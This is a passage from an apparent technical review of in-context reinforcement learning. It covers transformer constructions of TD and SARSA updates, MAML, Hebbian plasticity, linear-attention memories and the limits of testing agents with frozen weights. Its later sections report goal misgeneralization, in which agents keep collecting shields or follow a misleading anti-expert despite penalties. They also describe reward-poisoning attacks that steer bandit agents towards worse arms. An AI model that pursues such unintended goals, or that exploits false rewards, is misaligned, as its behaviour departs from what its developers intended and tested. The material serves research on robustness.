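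### How a map forms in the context

To see how the network represents places, Fang and Rajan used each position in turn as the query state and recorded the query token's activity in every layer. With one transition in the context, the activity vectors showed no spatial order. With 250 transitions, a plot of their two main directions of variation looked like the grid. In the tree mazes, the vectors separated into branches, which matched the real maze only coarsely. Setting all rewards in the context to zero hardly affected the grid pattern, so the pattern must come from the transitions.

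The same cell also came to produce similar activity in different rooms, even though its codes in those rooms were unrelated, and this similarity grew as the context got longer. The network seems to translate new codes into a coordinate system already stored in its weights. In that sense, much of its adaptation in the grids consists of recognizing a familiar room under new labels.

Part of the order could have come from the inputs, because neighbouring positions had somewhat similar codes. Fang and Rajan checked this by training another model on tree mazes with unrelated codes. Its first layer still roughly separated the two main branches, but the finer branching was less clear.

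### Testing for values and for route planning

A model-free learner should estimate the value of its current state, which is γᵈ when the only reward is d moves away. Fang and Rajan trained linear decoders to predict this value from the query token. The decoders worked well in the grids, but they were even better at predicting a similar quantity based on straight-line distance. For example, a cell four moves from the goal in a straight line and a cell two moves across and two up are both four moves away, so with γ = 0.8 both have a value of 0.41. Using straight-line distance would give 0.41 for the first cell and 0.53 for the second. Because the straight-line version fitted the network's activity better, the apparent values are probably a by-product of its map.

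In the tree mazes, the decoded values were reliable only within two or three steps of the reward, while the root is six steps away. This is good evidence against a simple value code at the query token, but a linear decoder could still miss values that the network encodes nonlinearly.

To test for planning, Fang and Rajan first used integrated gradients to estimate how much each remembered transition influenced the chosen action. This method adds up how sensitive the output is to an input as that input changes from a blank version to the real one. Transitions near the agent and near the reward had a strong influence, and those in between had little. They then blocked the query token's attention to every transition involving a chosen position on the route, one layer at a time. Blocking the positions between the agent and the reward did not make the predictions worse, although an agent that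 traced its route when choosing an action would need them.

Fang and Rajan conclude that the network's strategy is neither model-free nor model-based in the standard sense. They contrast this with earlier work that inferred planning from behaviour, such as that of Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues on the two-step task. But the block stopped only direct reading of information about the middle of the route. Memory tokens also attend to one another, so this information could have reached the tokens near the agent beforehand. The result is therefore stronger evidence against step-by-step planning at the moment of decision than against planning in advance.

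### Results stored in memory tokens

Fang and Rajan arranged the input so that they could detect computation done before the query. They put the query state last, rather than first as Lee and colleagues did, and prevented the transitions from attending to it. Anything a memory token contains was therefore computed without the query state.

In the tree maze, the agent has to turn left or right only at the six positions on the path from the root to the reward. At every other position except the reward, the best move is back to the parent. Except at the root, the network makes this move by default when it has no information about the reward. The network therefore has to determine whether the agent is on the path and, if so, which way to turn.

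Fang and Rajan forced the query token in the last layer to attend only to transitions involving one chosen position. The output did not change when that position was the agent's own. Decoders could extract two useful facts from the memory tokens for these transitions: whether the transition lay on the path to the reward, and which action would reverse it.

Suppose the reward lies beyond the left child of junction B. The record contains a step from B to its left child, a step back, and a step from B to its right child. The first step is the correct turn and the second is its reverse, so either one is enough to identify that turn. Fang and Rajan tested this by further restricting what the query token could read in the last layer. The output stayed the same when the token could read only on-path transitions towards the reward, or only those away from it. The predictions got worse when it could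 read only off-path transitions from the same position.

Decoding accuracy for the path label improved in earlier layers for transitions close to the reward and for those far from it, and in later layers for those in between. Fang and Rajan suggest that the label forms as the memory tokens link transitions backwards from the reward and mark the ones on the path, so that the query token can then read the label. This resembles planning backwards and storing the result.

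The interventions restricted only the last layer, so the query token could still attend to the whole context in earlier layers. It might already have encoded there that it was on the path, and used the last layer only to look up the turn. One could test this by letting the last layer attend only to on-path transitions from before the first reward. These cannot carry a path label, because tokens attend only to earlier tokens. A network that relies on the labels should then return to the parent, while one that only looks up the turn should still choose the correct turn.

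For the grids, Fang and Rajan propose that the network places the codes on its map, computes the direction from the agent to the reward, and moves in that direction. By the second layer, decoders could read both position and direction from the query token and from the memory tokens. Blocking the query token's attention to transitions near the agent or the reward hurt performance when done in the second layer but not in the first or third, so the second layer probably compares the two positions.

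However, stored directions can't be the whole explanation. The agent did equally well from cells that the walk had visited only before its first reward, and the tokens from those visits cannot contain the direction to a reward not yet found. The query token probably computes the direction from stored positions.

The evidence for a direction code is mainly correlational. The grid decoders also used rooms from the transformer's own training set, because the held-out rooms had too few goal cells. A stronger test would replace the stored reward position with another and check whether the agent heads there.

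Fang and Rajan analysed the best of several training runs for each environment. A six-layer model gave similar results for the arrangement of positions and the influence of memories in tree mazes, but these checks did not cover the path labels.

### A learning update computed by attention

Other researchers start from a known algorithm and work out weights that would make a transformer run it. Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, did this for temporal-difference (TD) learning, which estimates the value of each state under a fixed policy. Each state s has a feature vector φ(s), and its estimated value is w·φ(s). Given n transitions, one update is

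w ← w + (α/n) Σⱼ δⱼφⱼ, with δⱼ = rⱼ + γw·φ′ⱼ − w·φⱼ.

Here φⱼ and φ′ⱼ are the features of the states before and after transition j, and α is a step size. The TD error δⱼ is the reward plus the discounted value estimate for the next state, minus the value estimate for the current state.

The construction uses linear attention, which leaves out the softmax and can also be written as a weight matrix that changes with each step. The token for transition j contains φⱼ, γφ′ⱼ and a last entry that starts as the reward rⱼ. The query token contains φ(s) for the state in question and a last entry of 0. Almost all the trained weights are zero. The remaining ones make the last entry of each transition serve as its value vector, and make its score with the query token α times φⱼ·φ(s). Apart from a minus sign that the output reverses, each layer then adds

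(α/n) Σⱼ δⱼ φⱼ·φ(s)

to the query token's last entry. This is exactly how much one TD update changes w·φ(s). The layer also changes the last entry of every transition to its new TD error, ready for the next layer.

Suppose the record contains two steps, one from A to B with no reward and one from B to the end with a reward of 1. Suppose also that A and B have separate features, γ = 0.5 and α = 2, so α/n = 1.

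| Quantity | Start | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD error stored for A → B | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| TD error stored for B → end | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Estimated value of A | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Estimated value of B | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Layer 1 raises the estimate for B to 1. This makes the estimate for A too low by 0.5, and layer 2 corrects that error. As in Fang and Rajan's account, the memory tokens hold intermediate results as well as raw experience. But when each position has separate features, information about a reward moves back only one step per layer. Three layers would move it three steps, half the distance from the reward to the root of the tree maze, so this update alone could not guide an agent from the root.

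*Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (Liang and Lai, 2026) extended the approach to algorithms that improve a policy. SARSA applies the same form of update to the values of state–action pairs, and the agent then mostly takes the highest-valued action. It is a "semi-gradient" method because it treats the estimate for the next pair as a fixed target. Liang and Lai place the current w in the last token. That token's score with transition j equals δⱼ, and the transition's value vector is αφⱼ, so a single layer adds the whole correction to w. An ordinary program uses the new w to choose actions, records more steps, and feeds everything back into the transformer. The effects of experience therefore accumulate in w, which is part of the memory state, while the transformer's weights stay fixed.

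Actor-critic methods keep separate parameters λ for the policy and change them by (α/n) Σⱼ γʲδⱼgⱼ, where j numbers the transitions from zero. The vector gⱼ is the direction in which to move λ to make the action taken at step j more likely. The same attention scores work here, with gⱼ in the value vectors, but the input must already contain the discounted gⱼ. When Liang and Lai supplied raw policy features instead, the trained transformer no longer recovered the exact update, so the surrounding program carries out part of the algorithm.

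### Existence, training and use

A construction proves that a transformer can run an algorithm with suitable weights. It doesn't show that training finds such weights or that a particular trained agent uses the algorithm. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) constructs weights for several algorithms, including Thompson sampling. Wang, Blaser and colleagues call its construction overly complicated and note that nobody has shown that training would produce it. Wu and colleagues prove that transformers can approximate a very broad class of learning algorithms over a limited number of steps, so the existence of weights for one algorithm is weak evidence that a trained agent uses it.

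Wang, Blaser and colleagues also trained a three-layer linear transformer on 4,000 randomly generated tasks. They trained it only to estimate values well, and every entry of its matrices was free to change. Averaged over 30 runs, the learned matrices closely matched the construction, up to scaling. The matrices determine the whole computation in a network this simple, so reading them is enough to identify the algorithm it uses. TD learning did not emerge when every task had the same transitions or the same features, which suggests that the network needs varied tasks to learn a general method.

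The theory of why training finds these weights is less complete. For a single layer, Wang, Blaser and colleagues proved that once the weights take a certain form, which includes the TD solution, the average training update preserves that form, but they did not prove that training reaches it. Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, studied the same TD weights with an input that lists every state with its average transitions. They proved that the error in the value estimates shrinks to zero as layers are added, and that in deeper networks these weights are one global minimum of the training loss. There may be other minima, and training may not reach any of them. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Attention*, constructed a related TD method for standard softmax attention and proved a similar result about its weights.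 *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (2026) also proves a similar result, but restricts the trainable weights to a preset pattern.

Liang and Lai prove convergence, provided the weights start close enough to a solution. They train the network to match the SARSA or actor-critic update, so it learns to reproduce an algorithm its teacher already runs. After the network trained on 5,000 random MDPs, its matrices matched the construction, and its returns on 100 new MDPs closely followed the teacher's. A single-head softmax version did not do as well.

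| Work | Do the weights exist? | Does training find them? | Does a trained agent use the algorithm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Transformers as Decision Makers* | Proved for several algorithms | No evidence for the constructed weights | Not tested |
| Wang, Blaser and colleagues | Proved for TD learning | Yes in small experiments, with partial theory | Yes, in those small networks |
| Wang, Chandra and Zhang | Existing TD construction, with proof that its error vanishes as layers are added | Proved to be one minimum of the loss | Small experiments only |
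| Liang and Lai | Proved for SARSA and actor-critic | Yes, when the update is the training target | Yes, in those small networks |
| Fang and Rajan | No construction | Training produced another method | Partial evidence for stored intermediate results |

For larger agents, nobody can read the algorithm from the matrices, and decoders do not always identify it. Wu and colleagues trained transformers to identify a hidden target by consulting tools of known reliability and cost. They then tested the models on histories chosen in advance, where the candidate algorithms would behave differently. Models rewarded only for the final answer behaved most like a Bayesian planner that looks ahead over all remaining queries, while models rewarded for immediate progress behaved most like a rule that looks one query ahead.

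A small example shows how these rules differ. Suppose one of two answers has a probability of 0.7, and each of two tools is right 65% of the time. One contrary report lowers the probability to 0.56, which is not enough to change the answer, so an agent that looks only one query ahead finds no benefit in querying and answers at once. Two contrary reports lower it to 0.40, which is enough to change the answer. Using both tools therefore raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.70 to 0.74, and the planner will consult them if the penalty for querying them is small enough.

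Both agents would update their beliefs in the same way. Consistent with this, Wu and colleagues decoded these beliefs with similar error from models trained on different rewards, even though the models made different decisions. They caution that even the closest behavioural match, combined with such decoders, does not identify a unique internal algorithm.

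## Agents in which memory and weights are hard to separate

The tests so far require an experimenter to tell an agent's weights from its memory state. This is easy with a frozen LSTM agent, whose hidden state changes during a lifetime while its connection strengths stay the same. Other agents adapt by changing connection strengths. In some, the memory is a matrix that multiplies the network's activity, as a layer of weights does. Even in an ordinary transformer, the context has the same effect on the output as a certain change to the weights.

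### Gradient steps on the new task

MAML is the plainest case of adaptation that does change the weights. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, looked for starting weights θ from which one or a few gradient steps on a new task lead to good performance. If task i has the loss Lᵢ, a single step gives

θᵢ′ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ),

where α is the step size. The outer loop adjusts θ to minimise Σᵢ Lᵢ(θᵢ′), the total loss after each task's own step.

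An example with a single weight shows how MAML differs from ordinary pre-training. Suppose task A has the loss ½θ², task B has the loss 2(θ − 1)², and the step size α is 0.2. Pre-training on both tasks minimises the total loss before any adaptation, which gives θ = 0.8 and a loss of 0.40. One gradient step in each task then lowers the total to 0.208. MAML minimises the total loss after that step, which gives θ = 0.2. The total is 1.30 before the step and 0.064 after it. The loss of task B is steep, so a single step corrects most of the error there, and the starting point can lie closer to the solution of task A.

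In reinforcement learning, the loss is the negative expected return. The agent plays a batch of episodes with weights θ. A policy gradient step on those episodes then changes the weights to θ′, making actions that led to high returns more likely. The agent plays a new batch with θ′, which the outer loop uses to improve θ. The policy network had two hidden layers of 100 units and no memory, so its action probabilities for a given observation could not change within a batch.

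Finn and colleagues tested the method on a point that had to move to an unknown position in a square, and on two simulated robots, a cheetah and a four-legged ant, that had to run at an unknown speed or in an unknown direction. The robots performed well after two or three gradient steps, much sooner than agents that started from pre-trained or random weights. Pre-trained weights were sometimes a worse start than random ones. The reinforcement learning experiments did not include a recurrent agent such as RL², so they do not show which kind of adaptation works better.

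Adapting by gradient steps is slower than adapting through hidden state. Each gradient step for the cheetah used 20 episodes of 200 time steps, so the agent collected 4,000 time steps of experience before its policy first changed. Each gradient step also needs a backward pass through the network. Moeini and colleagues give this extra computation as one reason to prefer adaptation in context.

A change in the weights also doesn't imply that the agent has learned something new. The direction tasks had only two variants, forwards and backwards, and training covered both. The gradient step performed task inference by changing the weights to suit whichever of the two familiar tasks the robot was facing. When the task is over, the program discards θ′ and starts the next task from θ, so the adapted weights last for one lifetime, as a hidden state does.

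### Connections that change as the agent acts

Hebb's rule strengthens a connection when the neurons at both ends are active together. Miconi, Clune and Stanley (2018), in *Differentiable plasticity*, built this rule into recurrent networks by giving each connection a fixed part and a plastic part. The total strength of the connection from neuron i to neuron j at time t is

wᵢⱼ + αᵢⱼHᵢⱼ(t),

where w is an ordinary trained weight, H is a trace of the two neurons' recent joint activity, and α determines how much the trace counts. With x for a neuron's activity, the trace changes at every step:

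Hᵢⱼ(t + 1) = (1 − η)Hᵢⱼ(t) + ηxᵢ(t − 1)xⱼ(t).

The outer loop trains w, α and the rate η by gradient descent and keeps them from one lifetime to the next. The traces start at zero in each lifetime.

Suppose w is 0.5, α is 2 and η is 0.1. If both neurons have an activity of 1 for five steps, the trace H rises to 0.41 and the connection's strength rises from 0.5 to 1.32. If both are then silent for ten steps, the trace decays to 0.14 and the strength falls to 0.79. The trace belongs to the memory state, and w, α and η are the weights, but the network uses only the sum w + αH. Freezing the weights by switching off the outer loop therefore doesn't stop the connections from changing.

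Miconi and colleagues tested such networks in a 9-by-9 maze whose walls stayed the same in every lifetime, while an invisible reward was put in a new place each time. On reaching the reward, the agent received 10 points and was moved to a random square, so remembering the reward's location helped it collect more points over its 250-step lifetime. They compared three versions of a 200-neuron network, with 15 training runs each. Networks with a separate α for each connection collected clearly more reward than networks without plasticity. Networks in which all connections shared one α also plateaued at a low reward.

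The networks with a single shared α had about 40,000 traces, as many as the best networks, so extra storage alone does not explain the gain. The best networks did have about 40,000 more trained numbers than either of the other two kinds, which may account for some of their advantage. The networks without plasticity were plain recurrent networks, whereas Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues had used an LSTM, so the maze result does not show that plasticity outperforms a gated hidden state like an LSTM's. In a separate test of memorising 50-bit patterns, an LSTM with 2,050 neurons needed about 500,000 episodes to reach an imperfect solution, while a plastic network with 51 neurons needed fewer than 2,000.

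An experimenter could test where a plastic agent stores the reward's position by setting the neurons' activity to zero partway through a lifetime and leaving the traces intact, then, in another run, resetting the traces and leaving the activity intact. If the agent starts searching again only when it loses the traces, the position is stored in the connections.

*Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks* (2020) starts with random weights and changes them by Hebbian learning during each agent's lifetime. Random weights contain no knowledge of the tasks, so whatever the outer loop has found must lie in the learning rule. *Backpropamine* (2020) uses the network's own activity to regulate how plastic its connections are from moment to moment, so that activity partly determines when the network learns.

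### A memory in the form of a matrix

Because linear attention has no softmax, a transformer that uses it can replace its list of past steps with a single matrix S. At each step the network computes a key k, a value v and a query q from its input, and then

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ, with output Sₜqₜ.

The term vkᵀ is an outer product, a matrix whose entries are all the products of an entry of v and an entry of k. If S starts at zero, the output equals Σᵢ vᵢ(kᵢ·qₜ), the sum of all past values, each weighted by how well its key matches the current query. Linear attention computes the same sum from the full list of keys and values. A programmer can therefore store the agent's experience as the list, which looks like a context, or as the matrix, which looks like a layer of weights, and get the same actions.

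Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) pointed out in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* that this design is formally equivalent to one from the early 1990s. In the older design, a "slow" network trained by gradient descent writes the "fast weights" of a second network while both are running. The slow network's parameters correspond to θ, and the fast weights are the memory state.

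In a two-armed bandit, such a matrix can store rewards as values, with the key (1, 0) for the left arm and (0, 1) for the right, so S is a single row of two numbers. After a reward of 3 on the left and 1 on the right, S is (3, 1), and the query (1, 0) returns 3. If the left arm then gives a reward of 5, the additive rule changes S to (8, 1), and the same query returns 8, although the arm has never given a reward of 8.

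Schlag and colleagues replaced the additive rule with a version of the delta rule, which corrects what the matrix already contains:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ.

With β = 1 the left entry becomes 5, and with β = 0.5 it becomes 4. With β = 0.1, the rule is the same as the one used by the simple bandit learner described earlier, which moved an arm's estimate a tenth of the way towards each reward. The network computes a new β at each step, so it can learn when to make large changes to its memory.

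The matrix also has limited capacity. With two-entry keys, it can store only two arms without interference. If a third arm has the key (0.6, 0.8) and S is (5, 1), the memory returns 3.8 for that arm before the agent has ever pulled it. This estimate can be useful if arms with similar keys have similar rewards, but otherwise it is an error.

One delta-rule update to the matrix S is exactly one gradient step of size β on the squared error ½‖v − Sk‖². MAML also takes gradient steps, on parameters that are clearly weights. Evidence that an agent adapts by gradient descent therefore doesn't show whether the change is in its weights or its memory.

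The equivalence between attention memory and weights also means that an ordinary linear layer's weights can be described as a memory of its training data. For each training example, gradient descent adds the outer product of an error signal eᵢ and the input xᵢ to the initial weights W₀, so the trained layer's output for a new input x is W₀x + Σᵢ eᵢ(xᵢ·x). The sum has the form of linear attention over the training data. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) uses this form to show which training examples contribute to a given prediction.

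A self-referential weight matrix starts as a set of trained parameters and then serves as memory by changing itself as it runs. In *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022) built a layer that updates its whole matrix this way, using the delta rule. At each step, the current matrix produces the layer's output and the key, query and learning rates for its next update. They tested the layer on several reinforcement learning tasks at once, in procedurally generated games, and report competitive performance.

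According to *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023), the only trained part of such a layer is W₀, the initial value of its memory matrix. Resetting the matrix to W₀ removes what the agent has picked up in the current lifetime, whereas setting it to zero, as one would with an LSTM's hidden state, also erases the result of training.

The matrix also rewrites the part of itself that determines how it will respond to later evidence. If an experimenter saves it early and late in one lifetime and runs the same new history through both copies, they may respond differently, as two training checkpoints would, although no training took place in between. The function that computes the next matrix from the current one and the input has stayed the same, so the adaptation rule, as defined so far, has not changed. To separate the effect of further training from that of experience, the experimenter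 has to start each training checkpoint from its own W₀.

### Rewriting context as a change of weights

An ordinary transformer's weights stay fixed, and its context is a list. But *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proved that the context has the same effect on a transformer block as a change to the weights of the layer that follows attention.

Let a be the output of the attention layer for some query without the context, and a_C its output with the context. The next layer multiplies this output by the matrix W. To get the same result from a as from a_C, we need a matrix ΔW such that (W + ΔW)a = Wa_C, or ΔWa = W(a_C − a). One solution is

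ΔW = W(a_C − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖².

Multiplying this matrix by a gives W(a_C − a), because aᵀa = ‖a‖². The formula requires a to be nonzero. The matrix is a column times a row, so it has rank one, meaning all its rows are multiples of a single row.

For example, let W be the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 2, and let the context change the layer's input from (1, 0) to (1, 1). With the context, the layer gives W(1, 1) = (1, 2). The difference between the inputs is (0, 1), which W turns into (0, 2). The formula gives

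ΔW = [0 0; 2 0],

with rows separated by a semicolon. The sum W + ΔW is [1 0; 2 2], and multiplying it by the input without context, (1, 0), also gives (1, 2).

No stored weight has changed. Dherin and colleagues call the update implicit because the model never computes it. The output is just the same as if someone had made the change and removed the context. Other updates would give the same output. In the example, the second column of ΔW could hold any numbers because the second entry of the input is 0. The formula gives the smallest matrix that works, measured by the sum of its squared entries.

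The equivalence also holds for only one query at a time. Suppose that, for a second query, the same context changes the input from (0, 1) to (3, 1). The correct output is (3, 2), but the patched matrix gives (0, 2). This query needs its own patch, [0 3; 0 0]. In this example, adding both patches to the original matrix gives the correct output for both queries. But the resulting matrix also determines the output for every other input. For (1, 1) it gives (4, 4), which is correct only if the context changes (1, 1) to (4, 2).

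Dherin and colleagues also looked for a single patch that works approximately for many queries. They fitted one to as many as 100 queries in a one-layer transformer trained on linear regression. With enough queries, the patch came close to the full model's accuracy on 100 new ones. Writing such a patch into the model would actually change its weights, and the change would remain after the context is gone.

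### What follows from the rewriting

The theorem depends on few details of the network. If a skip connection also carries the input around attention, as in real transformers, the rewriting must change a later bias as well. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, objected that the original analysis covered only the last token and the first block, and that its skip connections differed from those used in practice. They extended the result to every token and block, with a different update for each position. The current version of *Learning without training* also covers stacks of blocks.

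Many recent models have no biases to absorb the extra change. In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) found other parameters that can absorb it, and tested the result on the language model Gemma 3. Given a new set of patches for every token, the model without the prompt chose the same tokens as the original model with the prompt, as long as the arithmetic was precise enough. They also found that the rewriting fails if a block rescales its output to a fixed length and has no trainable scale afterwards, because no change of weights can then reproduce a context that requires a different length. They know of no model in use with this design.

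Goldwaser and colleagues compute the patches by first running the model with the full context and recording the result at every layer. Because the patches come from the context's observed effect, the patched model cannot be used to predict that effect. The researchers caution that the equivalence does not show that the model carries out this learning algorithm.

The same caution applies to the claim that the context acts through gradient descent. Dherin and colleagues show that as tokens arrive, the successive patches follow gradient steps on a loss that changes with each token. But they also note that any sequence of changes can be written this way, by defining each loss to have the required gradient. This holds even for an untrained network with random weights, which may get no better with more context.

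The stronger evidence comes from comparing the patches with actual fine-tuning in a transformer trained on linear regression. The patches pointed in much the same direction as the weight changes that gradient descent made on the same examples, and both lowered the error at a similar pace. This result is evidence about what the model had learned to do with its context, which the algebra alone doesn't show.

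The theorem also applies to recurrent layers. For an RL² agent, a would be the GRU's output from the starting hidden state and a_C its output from the current one. If a isn't zero, every observation is then equivalent to a weight change in the next layer. If this counted as changing the weights, nearly every agent with a memory would change its weights, and the phrase would no longer distinguish RL² from MAML.

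### Questions to ask instead

When a change in an agent cannot be clearly classified as a change to its weights or its activations, it is more useful to ask whether the change survives a reset, how fast the agent makes it, which rule produces it, and whether it affects other tasks.

| Question | MAML | Hebbian plasticity | Linear attention | Rank-one rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it survive a reset? | Yes, until the program reloads θ | It survives clearing the neurons' activity, but not clearing the traces | No, if the reset includes S | No, it vanishes with the context |
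| How fast is it written? | After each batch of 20 to 40 episodes | At every step | At every step | Never; each query has its own equivalent change |
| Which rule writes it? | A policy gradient that the programmer chose | A Hebbian rule with trained α and η | Outer products or the delta rule, with trained keys and values | None; an analyst computes it afterwards |
| Does it affect other tasks? | Yes, if the agent keeps θ′ | Yes, if the traces carry over | Yes, if S carries over and the keys overlap | No, the patch fits one query |

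The answers in the first row depend on what the reset clears. A program written for LSTM agents may clear only the neurons' activity at the start of each task, leaving the traces or the matrix S intact because they are stored alongside the weights. The agent would then begin the next task with information from the last one, and its first attempt would look better or worse than it should.

The speed of adaptation affects how long such carry-over does harm. If the task changes from running forwards to running backwards without a reset, a MAML cheetah that has adapted to running forwards keeps doing so for a full batch of 20 episodes before its next gradient step. An agent with a plastic or matrix memory can start to correct itself within the first episode, if its trained update rule responds well to the drop in reward.

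The plasticity rule affects how long a change lasts without a reset. Under the rule above, a trace fades whenever its neurons are silent, and with η = 0.01 it halves about every 69 steps. Miconi and colleagues used Oja's rule, a different Hebbian rule, in the maze. It can keep a trace indefinitely without activity. If an operator never clears such traces, what the agent stored in one task can still influence its behaviour months later, as a weight update would.

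## What testing an agent with frozen weights establishes

Freezing an agent's weights guarantees that the same history always gives the same action probabilities, but it gives no assurance about how the agent will act on untested histories. An agent that keeps its memory for months can end up with a history unlike any it met during testing, and may then behave in ways its developers haven't seen, even though its weights are the ones they tested.

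The usual evaluation tests only a small part of the histories an agent could have. Wang and colleagues froze the weights, reset the hidden state at the start of every test lifetime, and drew test tasks from the training distribution or a slight modification of it. Every lifetime therefore started with an empty history and reached only histories that the agent's own actions produced on those tasks. Good results support a statistical claim about such lifetimes. If 1,000 of them contain no failure, the failure rate for lifetimes drawn the same way is below 0.3%, with 95% confidence. The figure doesn't apply to an agent that enters the same task with a week of other experience in memory.

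### Varying the history

Many agents act differently near the end of their lifetime, so a test that stops early can miss some of their behaviour. In *Learning Not to Learn* (2020), agents could reach either a large reward or a smaller one that was easier to get to. The paper reports that adaptive agents, once they had found the large reward, returned to it by a shorter path. When too little time remained to reach it, they headed for the small one instead.

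An agent's performance is harder to predict over lifetimes longer than those in training. *Learning to Cooperate with Unseen Agent via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained an agent for 50 steps at a time and tested it with unfamiliar partners for 500, and its performance stayed stable. Memo, the agent that kept all its old summaries, got much worse when run for eight times its training length.

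A long lifetime can also lead to situations that short ones rarely reach. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Rohin Shah and colleagues, 2022) describes a grid world in which an agent earns reward by collecting apples while monsters chase it. The agent can also collect shields, and when a monster attacks a shielded agent, both the monster and the shield are destroyed. Agents trained in 25-step episodes nearly always had monsters around, so shields were valuable. In 200-step tests, they kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone. The agents could see the whole grid, so the failure did not require a faulty memory.

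The tester should also vary what the agent has experienced before the test. *When Context Sticks* (2026) does this for transformers that make predictions, giving them misleading examples and then measuring how many examples of the current task they need to recover. For an agent already in use, the most relevant starting point is its present memory state. An operator can copy that state and the weights into a simulator and run many possible continuations, although the results are only as accurate as the simulator.

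### Following a misleading partner

The clearest case of a bad adaptation rule in a frozen agent comes from work on cultural transmission, the learning of behaviour from others. The agent has to visit coloured spheres in a simulated 3D world, in an order that varies between lifetimes. It gets a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each incorrect one. In training, an expert partner visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it.

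The agent also learned to remember what the expert did. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) describes expert dropout, which hides the expert for part of an episode. This encourages recall during training and can also be used to test it. If the agent cannot solve a course by exploring alone but succeeds while the expert is hidden, it must be using what it learned from the expert earlier.

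At test time, Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed it and kept losing reward, although it could observe the penalties. Ideally, it would have followed at first, noticed the penalties, and started looking for the correct order itself. Google DeepMind (2022) explains that the failure arose in its earlier research without anyone designing it, and a comment in the online discussion *more examples of goal misgeneralization* also says that nobody had to elicit it deliberately.

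The weights were fixed after training, so only the agent's memory state and momentary policy changed during this test as it picked up its partner's route. Its tendency to follow a partner despite penalties was therefore already part of the adaptation rule it had learned.

The agent kept entering the wrong spheres, even though it could have stopped losing reward by avoiding the spheres altogether. An inability to find the right order on its own might explain why it did not earn a high score, but it does not explain why it kept entering the wrong spheres.

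A Bayesian calculation shows how training could produce this rule. Suppose an agent that follows a good partner gets a penalty at 5% of spheres through its own mistakes, while one that follows a bad partner gets a penalty at 80%. Each penalty multiplies the odds that the partner is bad by 16. If 1% of training partners were bad, the probability that this one is bad rises to 14% after one penalty, 72% after two and 98% after three. If no training partner was ever bad, the probability stays at zero after any number of penalties, so an agent that had learned the training distribution perfectly would treat every penalty as its own mistake.

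The real network may not make any such calculation. Its actions may not depend on its rewards once it has a partner to follow. An experimenter could test this by replaying the same observations with the penalties changed to rewards. If the action probabilities barely change, the rule makes little use of reward.

### When the observed rewards are false

An agent that relies heavily on its rewards has a different weakness, since false rewards can mislead it. In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2025) tested frozen decision-pretrained transformers (DPTs) on five-armed bandits with 500 pulls. On about 40% of pulls, the agent observed a false reward chosen to lead it towards worse arms.

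They then trained the transformer further on corrupted records, still using the truly best action as the label. They also trained the programs that produced the false rewards at the same time, so the corruption became increasingly harmful. The table gives the average regret, the true reward lost compared with always pulling the best arm. Choosing arms at random would give a regret of about 167. Fixed corruption depends only on the current pull and its reward, while adaptive corruption also depends on the agent's earlier choices.

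| Learner | Accurate rewards | Fixed corruption | Adaptive corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 9 | 106 | 90 |
| Original DPT | 12 | 62 | 98 |
| DPT retrained on fixed corruption | 14 | 23 | 88 |
| DPT retrained on adaptive corruption | 21 | 38 | 37 |

Retraining restored most of the lost performance, but mainly against the kind of corruption used in retraining. The agent retrained on fixed corruption did about as badly as the original when the corruption was adaptive; the difference between 88 and 98 is well within the margin of error. Neither retrained agent beat the original when the false rewards were random.

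Thompson sampling also did badly, so this weakness isn't limited to neural networks. Its posterior updates are correct if the rewards are accurate, but here the rewards weren't. Sasnauskas and colleagues suggest that the retrained transformer approximates a posterior sampler that allows for corrupted rewards, though they don't have a complete proof.

The agent that followed the anti-expert gave its rewards too little weight, while the original DPT gave them too much. Making an agent more responsive to reward could therefore fix the first failure and worsen the second. An agent should trust a reward more or less depending on its source, and it can learn to do this only if its training includes cases where the source matters.

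### When the task changes midway

Even accurate rewards can mislead an agent if the task has changed since they were recorded. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, survey agents that must handle such changes with fixed weights. They count context as valid if it improves the agent's decisions in the current task, however old it is. A record from an earlier task can become harmful after a change and useful again if the old task returns.

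The counting agent from the earlier bandit example shows how a long record can slow recovery. Suppose arm A has won 40 of 50 pulls and arm B has won 5 of 10, and A's probability of winning then drops from 0.8 to 0.2. The agent will typically need about 50 more pulls of A before A's mean falls to B's. If A had won 8 of 10 pulls instead, about 10 more would be enough. An agent that kept only the last ten results from each arm would need about 5, however long it had played before.

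When the task stays the same, forgetting makes an agent choose less accurately because it has fewer results to compare. If two arms have win probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, an agent that compares ten results from each picks the worse arm about 33% of the time, compared with about 8% for an agent that compares a hundred from each.

Run and Ding point out that many evaluations cannot detect these problems, because each new task they test stays the same throughout the agent's lifetime. A benchmark that clears the agent's memory at each change is also too easy, since the agent never has to choose between old and new evidence. Average reward can hide the problem too. If the periods before and after a change are equally long, an agent that earns 0.9 per step before it and 0.5 after it averages 0.7, the same as an agent that earns 0.7 throughout.

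They propose testing the same agent, in the same situation after a change, with different contexts:

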